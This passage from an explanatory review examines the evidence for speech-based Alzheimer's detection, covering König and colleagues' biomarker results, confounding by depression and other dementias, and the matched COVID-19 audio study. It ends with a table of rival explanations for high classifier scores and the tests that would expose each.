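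The researchers compared the speech test's score with the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) and with amyloid and tau in spinal fluid. They excluded people with dementia from the biomarker analyses.

| Cohort | People | Setting | Correlation with MMSE | AUC for amyloid | AUC for tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 85 | Phone | 0.15, not significant | 0.69 (0.54–0.83) | 0.82 (0.70–0.94) |
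| Scotland | 77 | Phone | – | 0.56 (0.34–0.74) | 0.72 (0.56–0.88) |
| Germany, two cohorts | 159 | Phone | 0.44 | – | – |
| Sweden, primary care | 415 | App, in a clinic | 0.49 | 0.74 (0.67–0.81) | 0.82 (0.77–0.88) |

In the German cohorts, the score also correlated 0.51 with the PACC-5, a combined score from tests of memory, executive function and general cognition. These are moderate correlations. The weak correlation in Barcelona may reflect how similar the participants were, since all had normal test results and their MMSE scores averaged 29 out of 30.

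The best evidence comes from the Swedish participants, who used an app in a clinic with staff to help them. König and colleagues think this may have improved the results. Over the phone, the AUC for amyloid was 0.56 to 0.69, and both confidence intervals are wide. The AUC for tau in Barcelona was higher, at 0.82, but only seven participants had abnormal tau.

In Sweden, the score separated people with MCI or dementia from the rest with an AUC of 0.82. Criterion contamination probably inflates this figure somewhat, because the clinicians diagnosed MCI with the help of the RBANS, a standard set of tests, and the app used the RBANS word list. This overlap does not affect the tau result.

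People with tau were more likely to have MCI, but that explains only a little of the score's ability to predict tau. Judging by the groups' average scores and the number of people with tau in each, a score that reflected only the difference between MCI and normal cognition would have an AUC for tau of about 0.6. The score must therefore also have differed between people with and without tau who had the same diagnosis. The most likely reason is that those with tau had worse memories, which a memory test should detect. This is some of the better evidence that a speech score tracks impairment due to Alzheimer's disease, though it comes from a supervised test of word learning rather than ordinary conversation.

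Tests that rely on the sound of the voice have less support. König and colleagues cite an earlier study in which acoustic features identified amyloid in people with MCI with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.66 for conventional cognitive tests. The result is interesting, but it would be wise to run the same model on the silent parts of the recordings before believing it. *Linguistic Markers in Spontaneous Speech* describes a Dutch study in which people with amyloid but normal cognition paused more per word. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of features tested.

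König and colleagues write that their score is "not a diagnostic tool" and that the predicted risks didn't match the observed rates well in some cohorts. The analysis also left out people with incomplete recordings, who may have been more impaired.

### Alzheimer's disease or something else?

The phone test allows a limited check of discriminant validity, because the software also gives separate scores for memory, executive function and processing speed. If each score measures the ability it is named after, it should correlate most strongly with other tests of that ability. The study doesn't report those correlations. The PACC-5 includes memory tests, but the memory score had the weakest correlation with it (0.33) and the executive function score had the strongest (0.57). König and colleagues advise against reading the three scores as direct measures of particular abilities.

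They also had no negative control, an outcome the score should not predict. Hearing loss would be a useful one for a phone test, since people who mishear the words can't repeat them later.

Depression is the alternative explanation that should concern a clinic most. It is common in older people and can slow speech, reduce how much a person says, and impair memory. *Responsible development of clinical speech AI* lists changes in articulation, intonation and rate for both depression and Alzheimer's disease, but lists trouble finding words and vague, empty speech only for Alzheimer's. A test that uses transcripts should therefore have a better chance of telling the two apart than one that uses sound, although speech alone is unlikely to distinguish many conditions from one another, according to the paper.

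Most Alzheimer's speech datasets can't be used to test whether a classifier distinguishes Alzheimer's from other conditions that affect speech. ADReSS and ADReSSo contain only patients and healthy controls, and König and colleagues' study excluded people whose impairment clearly came from moderate or severe depression. *Listening to the Mind* reports that other researchers train classifiers to detect depression, stress and Parkinson's disease from the voice. All of these classifiers, including those for Alzheimer's, could be accurate in separate comparisons with healthy people while responding to the same slow, flat speech.

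A speech test's specificity depends on who takes it. A memory clinic might see 100 new patients, of whom 40 have Alzheimer's disease, 40 have depression and 20 are healthy but worried. The test flags 80% of the people with Alzheimer's and 20% of the healthy ones, so its published specificity, measured in healthy people, is 80%. If it also flags half of those with depression, it correctly clears 36 of the 60 people without Alzheimer's, and its specificity in this clinic is 60%. Of the 56 people it flags, 24 don't have the disease.

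Some of the depressed patients might have real memory problems, and a doctor who took the flag to mean Alzheimer's disease could miss a treatable illness.

Other dementias raise the same difficulty, and the little evidence available is discouraging. In Hernandez and colleagues' speech-clock study, people with frontotemporal dementia sounded even older for their age than people with Alzheimer's disease, so a doctor couldn't tell from a high score which of the two a patient had.

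Yeung and colleagues report that the original clinical diagnoses in the Pitt data matched later brain pathology in 86% of cases. If the same error rate applied to the 24 patients in the ADReSS test set, about three of them would have had a disease other than Alzheimer's. Jin and Matsui's system made only two mistakes among all 48 participants, so it may well have flagged at least one of them as having Alzheimer's. This is only suggestive because the numbers are so small.

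A developer could avoid the problem by claiming less. *Responsible development of clinical speech AI* proposes using speech as a non-specific warning, in which software follows one person over time and recommends further tests if their speech keeps getting worse. Such a tool wouldn't have to distinguish Alzheimer's disease from depression, because either would be a good reason to see a doctor. It would still have to distinguish changes in speech caused by either condition from changes in the recording caused by a new telephone.

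### What matching did to COVID-19 detection

Research on COVID-19 shows how much factors other than the disease can contribute to a test's apparent accuracy. During the pandemic, several teams reported that software could detect the infection from recordings of coughs and speech. Harry Coppock and colleagues tested this for the British government in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening over simple symptoms checkers* (2024). They collected recordings from 67,842 people, of whom 23,514 had tested positive.

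Their classifier had an AUC of 0.85 when evaluated in the usual way. But the infected people were much more likely to have symptoms, partly because of how the study had recruited them, so a classifier could do well by detecting any illness. When the researchers compared infected and uninfected people with similar symptoms and other measured characteristics, the AUC fell to 0.62. Asking people about their symptoms worked better than analysing the audio.

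A comparable check for Alzheimer's disease would compare patients with controls of the same age, sex, schooling and first language, recorded at the same site on the same equipment. ADReSS matches the groups on age and gender. Including people with depression in both groups, in equal numbers and with similar severity, would address the possibility that the test is detecting depression instead of Alzheimer's.

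Researchers can't match groups on a characteristic that the groups don't share. In the Chilean recordings with different sampling rates, for example, only seven patients could be matched to a control with the same rate, which is too few for a useful test. Matching can also remove real signs of the disease. Alzheimer's may make patients say less, and choosing controls who say equally little would hide that difference. The COVID-19 study had the same problem, since the infection causes the symptoms it matched on. Its matched result is best read as what the audio adds when the symptoms are already known, which is what matters for a screening service that can ask about them.

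Ferrer and colleagues suggest a simpler check for datasets that are too small to match speakers across groups. Researchers train a second model only on the speakers' characteristics, such as age, gender and accent group, and compare its performance with the audio model's. If the two perform about equally well, the audio model may only be inferring those characteristics from the recordings.

Few studies go this far. Huang and colleagues reviewed 83 studies of how to make Alzheimer's detection work on new data, 14 of them on speech and text. Most examined only technical differences, such as a change of equipment, and far fewer examined transfer to other populations or to a different diagnostic question. Each rival explanation needs its own test, because a model that passes one can still fail the others.

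| Rival explanation for a high score | Test that would expose it | Result that would support the rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Recording:** patients and controls had different rooms or microphones | Predict the diagnosis from silence; exchange the background noise between the groups | Silence predicts the diagnosis, or the predictions change with the background |
| **Group:** patients and controls differ in age, schooling, dialect or first language | Match the groups; compare the audio model with one that has only these characteristics; compare false positive rates among healthy people | The AUC falls after matching, the audio adds little, or the model flags healthy people in one group more often |
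| **Task:** the score reflects what people had to do more than how impaired they are | Give the same people two tasks; test on a held-out corpus that uses another task | People who score badly on one task do well on the other, or a feature reverses direction |
| **Label:** the diagnosis depends on the same kind of test as the score | Use an amyloid scan, a later diagnosis, or a doctor who hasn't seen the test results | Agreement is much lower with the independent standard |
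| **Other illness:** the model detects depression or another dementia | Include people with these conditions and report how many the model flags in each group | The model flags them about as often as people with Alzheimer's disease |
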